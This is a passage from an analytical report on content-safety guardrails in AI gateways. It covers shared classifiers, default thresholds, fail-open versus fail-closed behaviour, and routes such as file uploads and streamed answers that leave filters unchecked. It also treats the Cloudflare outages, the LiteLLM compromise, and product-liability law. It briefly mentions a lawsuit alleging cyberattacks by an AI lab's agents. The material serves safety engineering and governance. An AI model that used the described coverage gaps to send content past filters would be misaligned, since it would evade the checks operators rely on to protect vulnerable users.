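At a correlation of 1, the second filter adds nothing. Different thresholds don't help either if the scores are the same, because anything that passes the stricter threshold also passes the looser one. If the strict filter misses 10% of harmful messages and the lenient one misses 30%, both together still miss 10%.

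Suppose a bank sends requests through WSO2's cloud gateway to a model in Microsoft's service, with both filters on their default settings and giving the same text the same scores. Both filters have a threshold of 4 for hate and violence. For sexual content, Microsoft's threshold of 4 is stricter than WSO2's 5. WSO2's filter catches extra messages only for self-harm, and only those that score exactly 3. An auditor who counted the filters as two safety layers would be counting nearly the same protection twice.

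The two filters may read different text, which makes them less likely to make the same errors. TrueFoundry's Azure integration sends only the last message of a conversation, while WSO2's cloud filter reads the whole request unless the operator selects one field. The filters may also run different versions of the classifier. One filter can therefore catch some messages that the other misses, but these differences result from how vendors integrated their products, not from a plan to make the layers independent.

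When companies share a classifier, the pattern of errors across them changes more than the average error rate. Fifty firms using different classifiers might each miss some kinds of threat, but if they all use the same one, a phrasing that defeats it may work against all of them, and a faulty update could affect them all on the same day. The classifier's maker can also fix a missed phrasing for all its customers at once. Cen and colleagues name chokepoints and cascading failures among their reasons for mapping the AI supply chain, but they do not measure whether filters fail together.

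### What a default should decide

The file-configured WSO2 gateway is the best argument for strong defaults. Someone can add its content-safety policy and see it in the configuration, yet have no checking, because all the categories start at -1. A small application team with no labelled messages and no safety specialist is better protected by an imperfect filter than by an empty one, provided the filter prevents more harm than its wrongful blocks cause. Microsoft's model service is the only product in the comparison that gives such a team a filter by default.

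Required fields also help, because they prevent empty policies and make it clear that someone at the customer's organisation is responsible for the number entered. But they can't make that person think about the number, and an API Management operator can fill in the required field for two categories and leave out the others.

A reasonable compromise treats the four kinds of default differently. A vendor should turn the check on and include all the categories, because a team that never thinks about self-harm still needs the filter to detect it. The threshold should be provisional, and the vendor could ship it with measured error rates, label it as unreviewed in the dashboard and ask the application team to confirm or replace it after a trial on the team's own traffic. The classifier should stay fixed by default until the customer accepts a new version, and the vendor should let the customer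 run the old and new versions side by side first. Security fixes may justify exceptions, but TrueFoundry's switch from Azure to OpenAI changed what the filter measures.

This would give application teams more work, and some would confirm the default number without testing it. But the bank would know which of its thresholds someone had chosen and which were software defaults.

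## How gateway controls fail, and where the cause lies

A carefully chosen threshold protects nobody if the gateway never runs the check. The table lists six ways the gateway could fail the bank's customers.

| Failure | Example at the bank | Who could have prevented it | Who could have noticed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | The classifier gives a veiled threat of suicide a low score | The vendor, by better training; the application team, by testing on its customers' messages | The application team, from complaints about wrongful blocks; for misses, only someone who reviews passed messages |
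| Badly chosen setting | The threshold suits a different product | Whoever made or approved the setting | The platform team, from block counts; the application team, from complaints |
| No verdict | The classifier's servers are down | Whoever runs the classifier | The platform team, from alarms |
| Traffic never examined | A customer uploads a letter by a route without a filter | The vendor, by covering the route; the platform team, by closing it | Anyone who tests every route; the logs may show nothing |
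| Steps in the wrong order | The gateway answers from its cache before the filter runs | The vendor or the platform team, whichever sets the order | Whoever compares the records of different steps |
| Compromised gateway | Altered software copies the bank's access keys | The gateway's supplier; the platform team, by controlling updates | Security staff and outside researchers |

The application team can prevent few of these failures. It can test the classifier before launch, but most of the other causes are in equipment it doesn't run.

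### Settings that stop a check from running

Besides putting the threshold in the wrong place, a wrong setting can leave a guardrail checking nothing. API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, a manual page for the company's AISIX gateway, describes how this can happen. An AISIX guardrail works only where someone has attached it, for instance to a model, a team or an access key. If an administrator deletes the model, the attachment is deleted too. The guardrail stays enabled in the configuration, but the dashboard marks it "Not attached" and the gateway logs a single warning.

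Two teams can also cause this failure together, even when each makes a sensible change. Gateways often let an operator group several models so that a second supplier can take over when the first fails. In AISIX, a guardrail on a model runs when an application requests that model by name, but not when the application requests a group that contains it. Suppose the bank's platform team attached the self-harm filter to the chatbot's model and later created a group with a backup. An application team that switched to the group's name would gain the backup but lose the filter, unless someone had also attached it to the group.

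Settings can also cause a guardrail to block too much after a correct verdict. By default, an AISIX guardrail checks every message in a request, and some programs resend the whole conversation each time. One old message that matches a rule will then block everything the user writes afterwards. Operators can limit the check to the latest turn, but the guardrail then won't re-examine earlier messages.

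### When the checking service doesn't answer

Many gateways send text to a separate service for a verdict, and that service can be slow or unavailable. A gateway that fails open lets the traffic through without a verdict, and one that fails closed blocks it.

agentgateway's *External processing (ExtProc)* explains how the choice works when the gateway calls an outside program to inspect or change requests. If the bank ran its self-harm filter as such a program, a customer's message would go through these steps:

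1. The gateway tries to open a connection to the filter. By default it waits 10 seconds for an answer.
2. If no answer comes, the call counts as a failure. Under the default setting, fail closed, the gateway blocks the message. Under fail open, it forwards the original message to the model unchecked.
3. If the filter answers, the gateway begins to send it the body of the request, which holds the customer's words.
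4. If the filter breaks down after that point, the gateway returns an error, even under fail open.

Fail open therefore applies only before the gateway has sent any of the body. In the default mode, the gateway starts sending the body as soon as it connects, so the setting helps only when the gateway cannot connect. An operator who chose fail open to keep the chatbot running would still see errors whenever the filter crashed partway through a message.

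The fail-closed setting also has an exception. If the filter finishes with the request and closes its connection normally, the gateway treats this as a decision to stop checking, skips the remaining phases and returns the model's answer to the customer. A bug that made the filter close its connection too early could therefore leave every answer unchecked on a route that the bank had set to fail closed, and the gateway would not register a failure.

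Whoever configures the route sets the failure mode. An earlier version of agentgateway's page gave fail closed as the default, as the current version does, but its first example was set to fail open, so anyone who copied it overrode the default. The current example uses fail closed.

Other vendors have also chosen to fail closed. MuleSoft's policy rejects a request if Azure's classifier doesn't respond within 5 seconds, unless the operator has turned on fail open. According to a 2025 version of Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, the company's AI gateway blocks a request if any category is set to block and the checking model doesn't respond. Before version 0.11.0, API7's AISIX let a request through when the checking service was down, unless the operator had chosen otherwise, but since then it has blocked the request. Upgrading therefore reversed the behaviour for operators who kept their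 guardrails in a configuration file and had never set this option, even though the file hadn't changed.

### Which team bears the cost

When the checking service is down, a gateway that fails open lets every request through, and one that fails closed blocks every request. Failing closed is therefore better only if p × c_miss is greater than (1 − p) × c_block, where p is the share of requests that are harmful, and c_miss and c_block are the weights given to a miss and a wrongful block. The coding assistant and the public chatbot from the threshold example show how hard this condition is to meet. The table again counts a wrongful block as 1 and a miss as 10, and it covers a million requests sent during an outage.

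| | Coding assistant (0.1% harmful) | Public chatbot (5% harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the gateway fails open | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Harm if the gateway fails closed | 999,000 | 950,000 |
| Cost of a miss, in wrongful blocks, above which failing closed is better | 999 | 19 |

On these figures, both products would do better to fail open, although the chatbot was much better off with a strict filter than with none. A missed suicide threat may well matter more than 19 blocked questions about opening hours, so the bank could still reasonably choose to fail closed. The calculation also assumes a blocked message does as much harm in an outage as at any other time. Some customers would come back an hour later, which reduces the harm of failing closed, while others might need to report a stolen card at once.

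Who suffers depends on how the gateway fails. When it fails closed, customers lose the chatbot, the application team loses business, and the platform team gets an alarm and probably some angry calls. When it fails open, the chatbot appears to work normally, but customers who needed the filter are harmed, and the application team may only learn of it weeks later through a complaint. If managers judge the platform team by uptime, that team has a reason to prefer failing open, because its uptime figures stay good during the outage. A security team may prefer failing closed because it never sees the lost sales.

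The choice between failing open and failing closed should therefore belong to people who answer for the consequences of both, and one setting for a whole gateway is unlikely to suit every product. AISIX allows a separate setting for each guardrail, and guardrails that call an outside service can have different settings for prompts and answers. Separate settings don't guarantee that at least one check will always run. If a bank fails open on prompts and closed on answers, but both checks call the same service, an outage will stop both, and the bank will pay to run a model whose answers it withholds.

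When a check fails, the bank's gateway could return the helpline number and a phone number for the bank, instead of silence or an unchecked answer. This would serve a customer in distress better than "service unavailable".

A gateway should leave a record whether it fails open or closed. MuleSoft's policy writes "service_unavailable" into a response header in either mode. AISIX records why a request went through unchecked, and its metrics carry an error label that marks blocks caused by an outage, which would otherwise look like blocks caused by a rule.

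### Traffic that the guardrail never examines

A fail-closed setting does not help on a route where no check runs, because there is no check to fail. In AISIX, guardrails do not apply to the routes for uploading and downloading files. An uploaded file passes through unchanged, even if the gateway would have blocked the same words in a chat message. The usage record does not show that the file went unchecked. API7 documents the gap and advises customers to screen files before they reach the gateway, but this helps only if the person who builds the upload feature reads the manual.

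MuleSoft sells two policies that call the same Azure classifier but differ in how they handle streaming, in which an application receives an answer piece by piece as the model generates it. The policy for ordinary traffic to language models does not check streamed answers, even when the operator has turned on response checking. The *A2A v1 Azure Content Guardrails Policy*, which covers messages between AI agents, checks streamed answers by default. It collects at least 256 characters, sends them to the classifier, and ends the stream if they break a rule.

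Application developers usually turn on streaming because users dislike waiting for a complete answer. With the first MuleSoft policy, turning on streaming also removes the output filter, even though the platform team's configuration still shows response checking as on. As of August 2026, the guardrails in Cloudflare's AI gateway did not yet support streamed responses either. When that gateway can't identify the model type, it checks only the prompt.

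The agent policy also has gaps. It doesn't check messages that use gRPC, a common format for traffic between programs, and it adds none of its usual headers to them, so nobody can use the headers to count them. Operators can also save money by having the policy check only a sample of sessions, and MuleSoft's example checks half. The policy marks each skipped session "sampled_out" in the headers, so anyone who reads them can count the skipped sessions.

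An update can also reduce what a gateway scans. On some routes, AISIX used to scan the reasoning that some models write before their answers, as a side effect of how it read responses. It no longer does, so a response that contains a forbidden term only in its reasoning would have been blocked before but now gets through.

The vendor could prevent most coverage gaps, and the platform team could at least close the routes its filter doesn't reach. Someone can find the gaps by putting an invented phrase on the blocklist and sending it through every route the application uses, with streaming on and off. The test needs both the application team, which knows the routes, and the platform team, which can see whether the guardrail reacted.

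### Steps in the wrong order

A gateway can produce a wrong result even when every step works correctly. Foster gives an example with redaction, the removal of personal data from a message. The gateway deducts a request's 500 tokens from the application's budget, then redacts 80 tokens of personal data and sends the remaining 420 to the model. The application has therefore used 80 tokens of its budget on text the model never received. If all its requests were like this, a budget of one million tokens would run out when the model had received 840,000.

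The remedy is to count after redacting. That is simple once someone knows that the count depends on redaction, but a security team may be responsible for redaction and a finance team for budgets. The application team sees only that its chatbot stops working before the end of the month. Finance staff could find the cause by comparing the gateway's count with the supplier's bill.

Some ordering errors affect safety directly. If a gateway searches its cache before it runs the guardrail, it can serve a stored answer to a request it should have rejected. If it writes its log before it redacts the prompt, any card number it removes from the prompt will remain in the log.

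Retries complicate the order further, because the gateway may not need to repeat every step when a connection to a model fails. Foster would skip the guardrail, since the text hasn't changed and the result would be the same. But Foster also notes that some guardrails depend on which model will answer. If the retry goes to another supplier's model, a rule written for the original model may be wrong for the new one, and the gateway would need to run the check again.

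### What a jump in rejections means

Suppose the bank releases a new version of its gateway configuration and the number of blocked messages doubles within the hour. According to Foster, a spike after a deployment means a misconfigured policy, not a security event.

The arithmetic supports this where harmful requests are rare. In the earlier example with one harmful request in a thousand, only 900 of the filter's 10,890 blocks were correct. Harmful requests would have to become about thirteen times as common to double the number of blocks on their own. A rise in the false positive rate from 1% to about 2.1% would also double it, and a new threshold or a changed template can easily cause such a rise.

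Foster's rule is too firm to follow without checking. A product launch can cause a jump in blocks by bringing in new users who behave differently, and a gateway that fails closed will show a similar jump when its classifier goes down. The quickest test is to reverse the change and see whether blocks fall. A platform team can do that in minutes, but someone who knows the product has to read a sample of the blocked messages to learn what went wrong.

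### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Two outages at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, show how a shared security feature can disrupt the traffic it is meant to protect. Neither involved an AI guardrail, so both are analogies.

At about 11:20 UTC on 18 November 2025, users of many websites began to see error pages. Cloudflare published its explanation the same day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). The cause was in Bot Management, a feature that uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A change to database permissions made a routine query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file listing the traits the model uses. The software normally used about 60 traits and had room for 200. The larger file exceeded that limit, and the proxy that carries customers' traffic crashed.

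The same file caused different failures in two versions of the proxy. The new version returned errors, so it in effect failed closed. In guardrail terms, it gave no verdict. The old version kept running but gave wrong verdicts. It scored all traffic as zero, which would have led customers with rules to block bots to turn away many real people.

Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, because the network kept recovering and failing again and the company's status page happened to go down too. The network fluctuated because the system generated the file every five minutes, and early on only some of the files were bad. Traffic was largely normal by 14:30, and all systems were normal by 17:06. Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, called it the company's worst outage since 2019 and apologised to its customers and to the wider internet.

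On 5 December, Cloudflare was adjusting its web firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers switched it off. This triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years in Cloudflare's older proxy (Cloudflare, 2025). The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Websites went down only for customers who were on the older proxy and had turned on Cloudflare's managed firewall rules.

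Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that both outages involved a configuration change sent to the company's whole network within seconds. The company released new software in stages and watched for problems at each stage, but it didn't do this for configuration changes. A platform team takes the same risk when it edits a guardrail's threshold for fifty applications at once. It could apply the new value to one application first and compare the block rates.

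During the November outage, many customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because the login page depended on another Cloudflare product that had also failed. This left them unable to change settings they were entitled to change. Some organisations presumably found ways around the outage, since Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for them to ask afterwards, including which emergency routing changes they had made and who had approved them.

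After the November outage, Cloudflare published a technical account and its staff spoke directly with hundreds of customers. In May 2026, the company reported that it now rolls out most configuration changes in stages and has a new order of preference for failures. A system that receives a file it can't read should keep using the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no such file exists, the system fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Cloudflare chose to fail open for Bot Management.

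A bank could copy the first part of this by having its gateway keep enforcing the old guardrail policy when it receives a broken one. But an old configuration can't replace a classifier that has stopped responding, and Cloudflare's choice to fail open isn't necessarily right for a bank. If bots get through for an hour, the website's owner bears most of the harm and can decide to accept it, but a customer in distress has had no say in how the bank's filter fails.

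### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of the AI gateway LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. The altered code searched for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. A gateway is an unusually valuable target for such code because it may hold the keys for every model supplier that an organisation uses.

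Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, gave users the company's explanation of the attack in *Security Townhall Updates*, after first presenting it at an online meeting. They believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a compromised security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its release process. They name three weaknesses in that process: all its steps shared one environment, that environment contained long-lived publishing credentials, and LiteLLM had not fixed which version of Trivy it used. Because of the shared environment, the scanner had access to credentials it didn't need.

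LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's duration is probably more accurate, since its own staff carried out the quarantine. The difference matters to a platform team deciding which installations to inspect. LiteLLM's advice covers a longer period than either estimate, asking anyone who installed or upgraded the package that day between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check. The number of affected organisations is harder to establish, since one company's automated systems may download a package many times.

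FutureSearch (2026), a LiteLLM user, was the first to report the package to PyPI, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI received 13 reports in all and acted 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first. According to the security company Trend Micro, people noticed the malicious code only because a bug in it crashed a machine. Without the bug, the code might have collected secrets for much longer.

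Exposure depended on how users installed LiteLLM. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the latest version. Organisations that ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package with fixed versions of its components, were not affected. A platform team can get similar protection by fixing the versions it installs, or by waiting a few days before accepting a new one. PyPI recommends both, though it warns that a waiting period should not delay urgent security fixes. An application team that only sends requests through the gateway does not control how the gateway is installed or updated.

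At least one company, Mercor, suffered a serious loss. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI labs, confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Its spokesperson said it would communicate with customers and contractors directly "as appropriate". The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor and that a class action covered more than 40,000 people. Those people had probably never heard of LiteLLM, and the explanation had to reach them through two companies.

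Attackers can target the guardrail service as well as the gateway. agentgateway can let an external processor choose where a request goes, and the manual warns operators who use this feature to treat the processor as part of the gateway's trust boundary. The platform team should therefore vet a guardrail vendor as strictly as the gateway vendor.

### The missing case

The loss at Mercor came from stolen data. News coverage up to early December 2026 appears to contain no documented case of someone being harmed because a gateway's guardrail missed or blocked a message. Court files or incident databases may contain one.

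The closest event is a real failure of an AI guardrail in Cloudflare's network on 27 October 2026. *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026), a notice on the company's status page, reported intermittent failures in detecting unsafe topics. The notice mentions no harm, and includes no information on how many requests were affected or whether they went through unchecked.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because few organisations keep the records that would reveal it. To trace a harm to a guardrail, an investigator would need to know:

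- what the person wrote, what the chatbot answered, and when
- which route the messages took, and which policy applied to them there
- the guardrail's score, threshold and verdict, or the reason it gave none
- which version of the classifier was running
- what happened to the person afterwards

At the bank, the platform team might hold the middle three items, and the application team might hold the first and last. Someone would have to connect them, ideally by a shared identifier for each request. The investigator could then run the message through the same classifier at a corrected setting to see whether the guardrail would have caught it. This test is impossible once the vendor has replaced and deleted that classifier.

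Even good logs can be incomplete. In AISIX, an empty field for the bypass reason doesn't prove that the gateway screened the whole request. Fuller records would also create a privacy risk, because conversations about debt and suicide are among the most sensitive data a bank could hold and would be worth stealing. Keeping the scores and version numbers for years, but the text only for a limited time or after a complaint, would reduce that risk.

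Public sources can connect a failure to the harm it caused only if someone has already made that connection. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, links the compromised package to the exposure of data at Mercor. That link was easy to make because Mercor confirmed it. If the bank's filter had been down on the evening the customer wrote about life insurance, the family would have no way of knowing that a filter existed. The evidence would be in the bank's files, and outsiders would probably see it only if a court or a regulator demanded it.

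## Who pays for a failure under contract and liability law

If a court obtained the bank's files and found that the filter had failed, it would still have to decide who pays. Between companies, that depends mostly on their contracts. A customer's family has signed no contract, so its claim depends on liability law.

### Shared responsibility models

Cloud companies usually describe the division of duties with a shared responsibility model. The cloud company is responsible for the service it runs, and the customer is responsible for how it configures and uses that service. If a bank rents storage, the cloud company must secure the machines, and the bank must not leave its files open to the public. The model binds the two companies only as far as their contract includes it, because the model itself is not law.

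Microsoft has extended its model to AI by dividing an AI system into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. Responsibility generally goes to whoever performs a task. Who supplies the content filter therefore depends on what the customer buys:

- For a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft takes responsibility for the whole application, including its safety systems.
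- For a rented model, Microsoft builds in a filter and shares responsibility for tuning and integration with the customer. The application needs its own safety system as well.
- For a customer's own model on rented machines, the customer secures the model and the application, so it has to supply the filter.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, has a more detailed scheme called the AI Controls Matrix. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* describes it as a spreadsheet of 243 controls in 18 domains, with a typical owner for each control: the model provider, the AI customer or several parties together. Version 1.1, published in 2026, addresses five roles, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026): model providers, cloud service providers, orchestrated service providers, application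 providers and AI customers. The orchestrated service provider is probably the closest match for a gateway vendor, which has no obvious place in Microsoft's three layers. If so, the lab would own the filter on its API, the gateway vendor the classifier, and the bank the threshold.

The bank fits two of the five roles, since it is a customer of the lab and the provider of an application to its own customers. Neither scheme divides the bank further, so a mistake by either its platform team or its application team is the bank's responsibility.

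### What standard contracts promise

Standard terms leave the customer with even more of the loss than these models suggest. The table compares the 2025 terms of an AI lab and a cloud company with a gateway's open-source licence.

| | Anthropic's commercial terms | AWS's customer agreement | LiteLLM's MIT licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about filter accuracy | None; service supplied "as is" | None; service supplied "as is" | None; software supplied "as is" |
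| Limit on the supplier's liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid for the service concerned in the previous 12 months | Excludes liability altogether |
| What the customer must do | Judge whether outputs suit its use, and whether a person should review them | Configure and secure its use of the service | Everything needed to run and test the software |

Companies often revise such terms, and a large bank can negotiate its own. For a customer that accepts the standard terms, the cap matters most. Suppose the bank pays a vendor €20,000 a year for its classifier, and a faulty update costs the bank €2 million in compensation. If the cap equals twelve months of fees, the bank could recover at most €20,000, or 1% of its loss.

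Cloud companies commonly promise a level of uptime and refund part of the fee when they miss it. Uptime measures whether a filter responds, but not whether its answers are right. An advertised catch rate of "up to 88%" doesn't help much either, because it sets no minimum. A bank that wants an enforceable promise of accuracy has to write a test into the contract. For example, the vendor could promise that at a threshold of 0.5 its classifier will catch at least 85% of the harmful messages in an agreed sample and wrongly block at most 1% of the harmless ones. The bank could rerun the test after each update and end the contract if the classifier failed.

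### The Capital One breach

The Capital One breach of 2019 shows how these arrangements work after a real failure. It didn't involve AI, but it began in a similar piece of equipment. Capital One, a US bank, ran a web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests to a website, on machines it rented from AWS. The bank had configured the firewall wrongly, and a former Amazon engineer exploited the mistake in three steps:

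1. She sent the firewall a request that it passed on to an internal AWS service, one that outsiders should not be able to reach.
2. The internal service replied with temporary credentials belonging to the firewall.
3. The credentials had broader permissions than a firewall needs, so she could use them to list and copy the bank's stored files.

The files held data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud and for being slow to correct the problems. The regulator treated the bank as responsible for deciding to move and for managing the resulting risks.

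Customers sued Capital One and Amazon. They argued that Amazon knew its internal service could be tricked in this way and should have protected it better. Amazon blamed Capital One's configuration. In September 2020 a federal judge in Virginia allowed negligence claims against both companies to proceed, so the shared responsibility model did not get the negligence claim against Amazon dismissed at the start. The case settled before any court decided whether Amazon shared the blame. Capital One agreed to pay $190 million, less than $2 for each of roughly 98 million class members before legal fees, and the settlement also released the claims against Amazon.

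Amazon introduced a better-protected version of the internal service in November 2019, four months after the breach became public. A supplier may therefore be able to make a customer's mistake less dangerous, even where the contract makes the customer solely responsible for the configuration. The same is true of a gateway vendor whose default settings leave a category of harm unchecked.

### The EU's new product liability rules

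The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, will let injured people in the EU claim compensation without proving that anyone was at fault. They will still have to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text mistakenly gave the date as 9 December, which the EU has since corrected, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026).

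Software is now expressly a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A bank that builds a chatbot and offers it to customers is probably a manufacturer too, even if the chatbot is free. A chatbot that went into service in 2025 stays under the 1985 rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product.

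The directive covers only some kinds of loss:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, though other laws may. The leak at Mercor would not qualify, because copying data does not destroy it. Most wrongful blocks would not qualify either. The bereaved brother who received a helpline number was probably upset, but he would need a medically recognised injury to claim.

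A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. For products whose whole purpose is to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, the European Parliament and Council require courts to take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. A self-harm filter seems to be such a product. Not every missed message is a defect, since nobody can reasonably expect a classifier to catch everything. But if the filter makes too many mistakes, a warning in the manual that it makes mistakes will not by itself excuse it.

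Manufacturers will often argue that the harm came from information. The new directive excludes information as such, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that a newspaper with wrong health advice was not a defective product. A chatbot's answer is also text, but the new directive names AI systems as software that can cause damage when it runs, and a claimant would complain that a guardrail failed to act, whatever the text contained. The claimant's argument looks stronger for the guardrail than for the model, but no court has yet ruled on either.

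### Is a gateway guardrail a component?

A component is any item, tangible or not, that is integrated into a product or connected with it. Components include related services, which are digital services without which the product could not perform one of its functions, such as the traffic data in a navigation system. If a component is defective, both its maker and the maker of the product can be liable.

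The bank's guardrail is most likely a component because it is software connected to the chatbot, and supplying it over the network doesn't change that. Whether it is also a related service could depend on how an engineer configures the gateway. If the gateway fails closed, the chatbot stops working without the classifier, which clearly fits the definition. If it fails open, the chatbot keeps working, and a lawyer would have to argue that screening for self-harm is one of the chatbot's functions. The classification rarely changes the result, because the guardrail is software in either case. Internet access is not a related service, but a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection can be defective. A court could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot that fails open and gives unchecked answers whenever its filter is unreachable.

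The product's maker is liable for a defect in a component only if the component is within the maker's control, meaning that the maker installed it or agreed to its use. Making a connection technically possible does not count as agreement. Suppose the bank had bought a finished chatbot and routed its traffic through the bank's own gateway without asking the seller. The seller would not be liable for a defect in the gateway's filter, but the filter's maker still could be.

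Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software they still control, and being able to send updates counts as control. A vendor that retrains its classifier every week therefore stays responsible for each version. However, a component maker is not liable if the defect is due to the design of the larger product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. If the bank raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the vendor would argue that the bank's design caused the failure. The bank might reply that the vendor offered the setting without publishing what the classifier would miss at that threshold.

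Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. If a bank builds its gateway from a volunteer project, the bank, rather than the volunteers, would be liable for the project's defects. The rule is less clear when a company gives away a basic version and sells a fuller one. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, has the impression that a commercial setting matters more than whether the software is free.

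When several companies are liable, the injured person can recover the whole sum from any of them, and the one that pays can seek a share from the others. No contract can limit what the injured person receives. A court can order a defendant to hand over relevant evidence, and if the defendant fails to, the court must presume that the product was defective. This gives the bank a reason to keep the scores, thresholds and version numbers that an investigator would need. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

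### Which countries have passed the rules

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries will be late. In September 2026 Lanphear and colleagues counted three member states with finished laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage, and five with no visible progress, including Spain and Portugal. Germany has since finished its law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the official gazette published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria's justice ministry finished consulting on a draft on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

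The delay matters to claimants because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. Until Spain acts, a Spanish customer would have to rely mainly on the old law, although Spanish courts must read it in line with the directive where they can.

The national laws will also differ. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Finland's draft, like its existing law, does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, which most other countries are keeping. Finland and Sweden have also dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, as Lanphear and colleagues point out, which may make that presumption easier to use. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first court rulings will establish when a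 software fault justifies compensation.

Each country still sets its own rules for claims based on negligence. The European Commission withdrew a proposal for common rules on AI liability in 2025, and in October 2026 EU lawmakers were divided over whether to revive it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Cases in North America

US courts have begun to consider when an AI supplier shares liability with its customer, though none seems to have ruled on a gateway guardrail. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the maker of software that screens applications for employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the applicant pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it part of the work of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claims proceed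 on behalf of applicants nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated. A gateway vendor could face a similar argument if its classifier determines which customers a bank will answer, but *Mobley* rests on employment law and may not apply elsewhere.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is closer to the bank's case. A mother sued Google and the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and let proceed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither theory reached a jury.

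In a third case, which is only beginning, California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026 after alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents and models. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The case may help establish what safeguards a lab owes to outsiders, though it concerns the lab's own testing rather than a customer's filter.

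The clearest ruling against a company that used a chatbot is the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and awarded the passenger about C$800. The decision does not bind other courts, but a bank that blamed its chatbot, or a filter inside it, would probably lose too.

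### Who could sue over the bank's chatbot

Suppose the new EU rules apply and the customer with the mortgage was seriously injured after the chatbot explained how to claim on the life insurance.

| Who sues | Whom | For what | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | The bank | A defective chatbot; carelessness; breach of contract | Proving that a working filter would have prevented the injury |
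| The customer | The gateway vendor | A defective component | The vendor may blame the bank's threshold |
| The customer | The lab | A defective model | The model answered what looked like an ordinary question about insurance |
| The customer | The cloud provider | Supplying a defective model | It may count only as a distributor |
| The bereaved brother | The bank | Carelessness or breach of contract | Showing a loss that the law compensates |
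| The bank | The gateway vendor | Breach of contract, or a share of the compensation | "As is" terms and the liability cap |

If the customer had died, the family might be able to claim instead, depending on national law. A distributor is liable only if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month. But if the lab is outside the EU and the cloud provider first placed the lab's model on the EU market, the provider may be an importer, which is liable alongside the manufacturer.

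The bank is the easiest party to claim against, because the customer knows its name and has a contract with it. But the first difficulty in the table is serious, because nobody can be sure what the customer would have done with the helpline number the filter would have sent. The presumptions help most with technical questions, such as why the classifier gave a low score, and less with this one.

The table lists neither the platform team nor the application team because a team is not a legal person. An employer normally pays for its employees' mistakes at work. Liability law therefore gives the bank a reason to decide who owns the threshold, but doesn't determine the answer.

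### Can contracts divide the loss efficiently?

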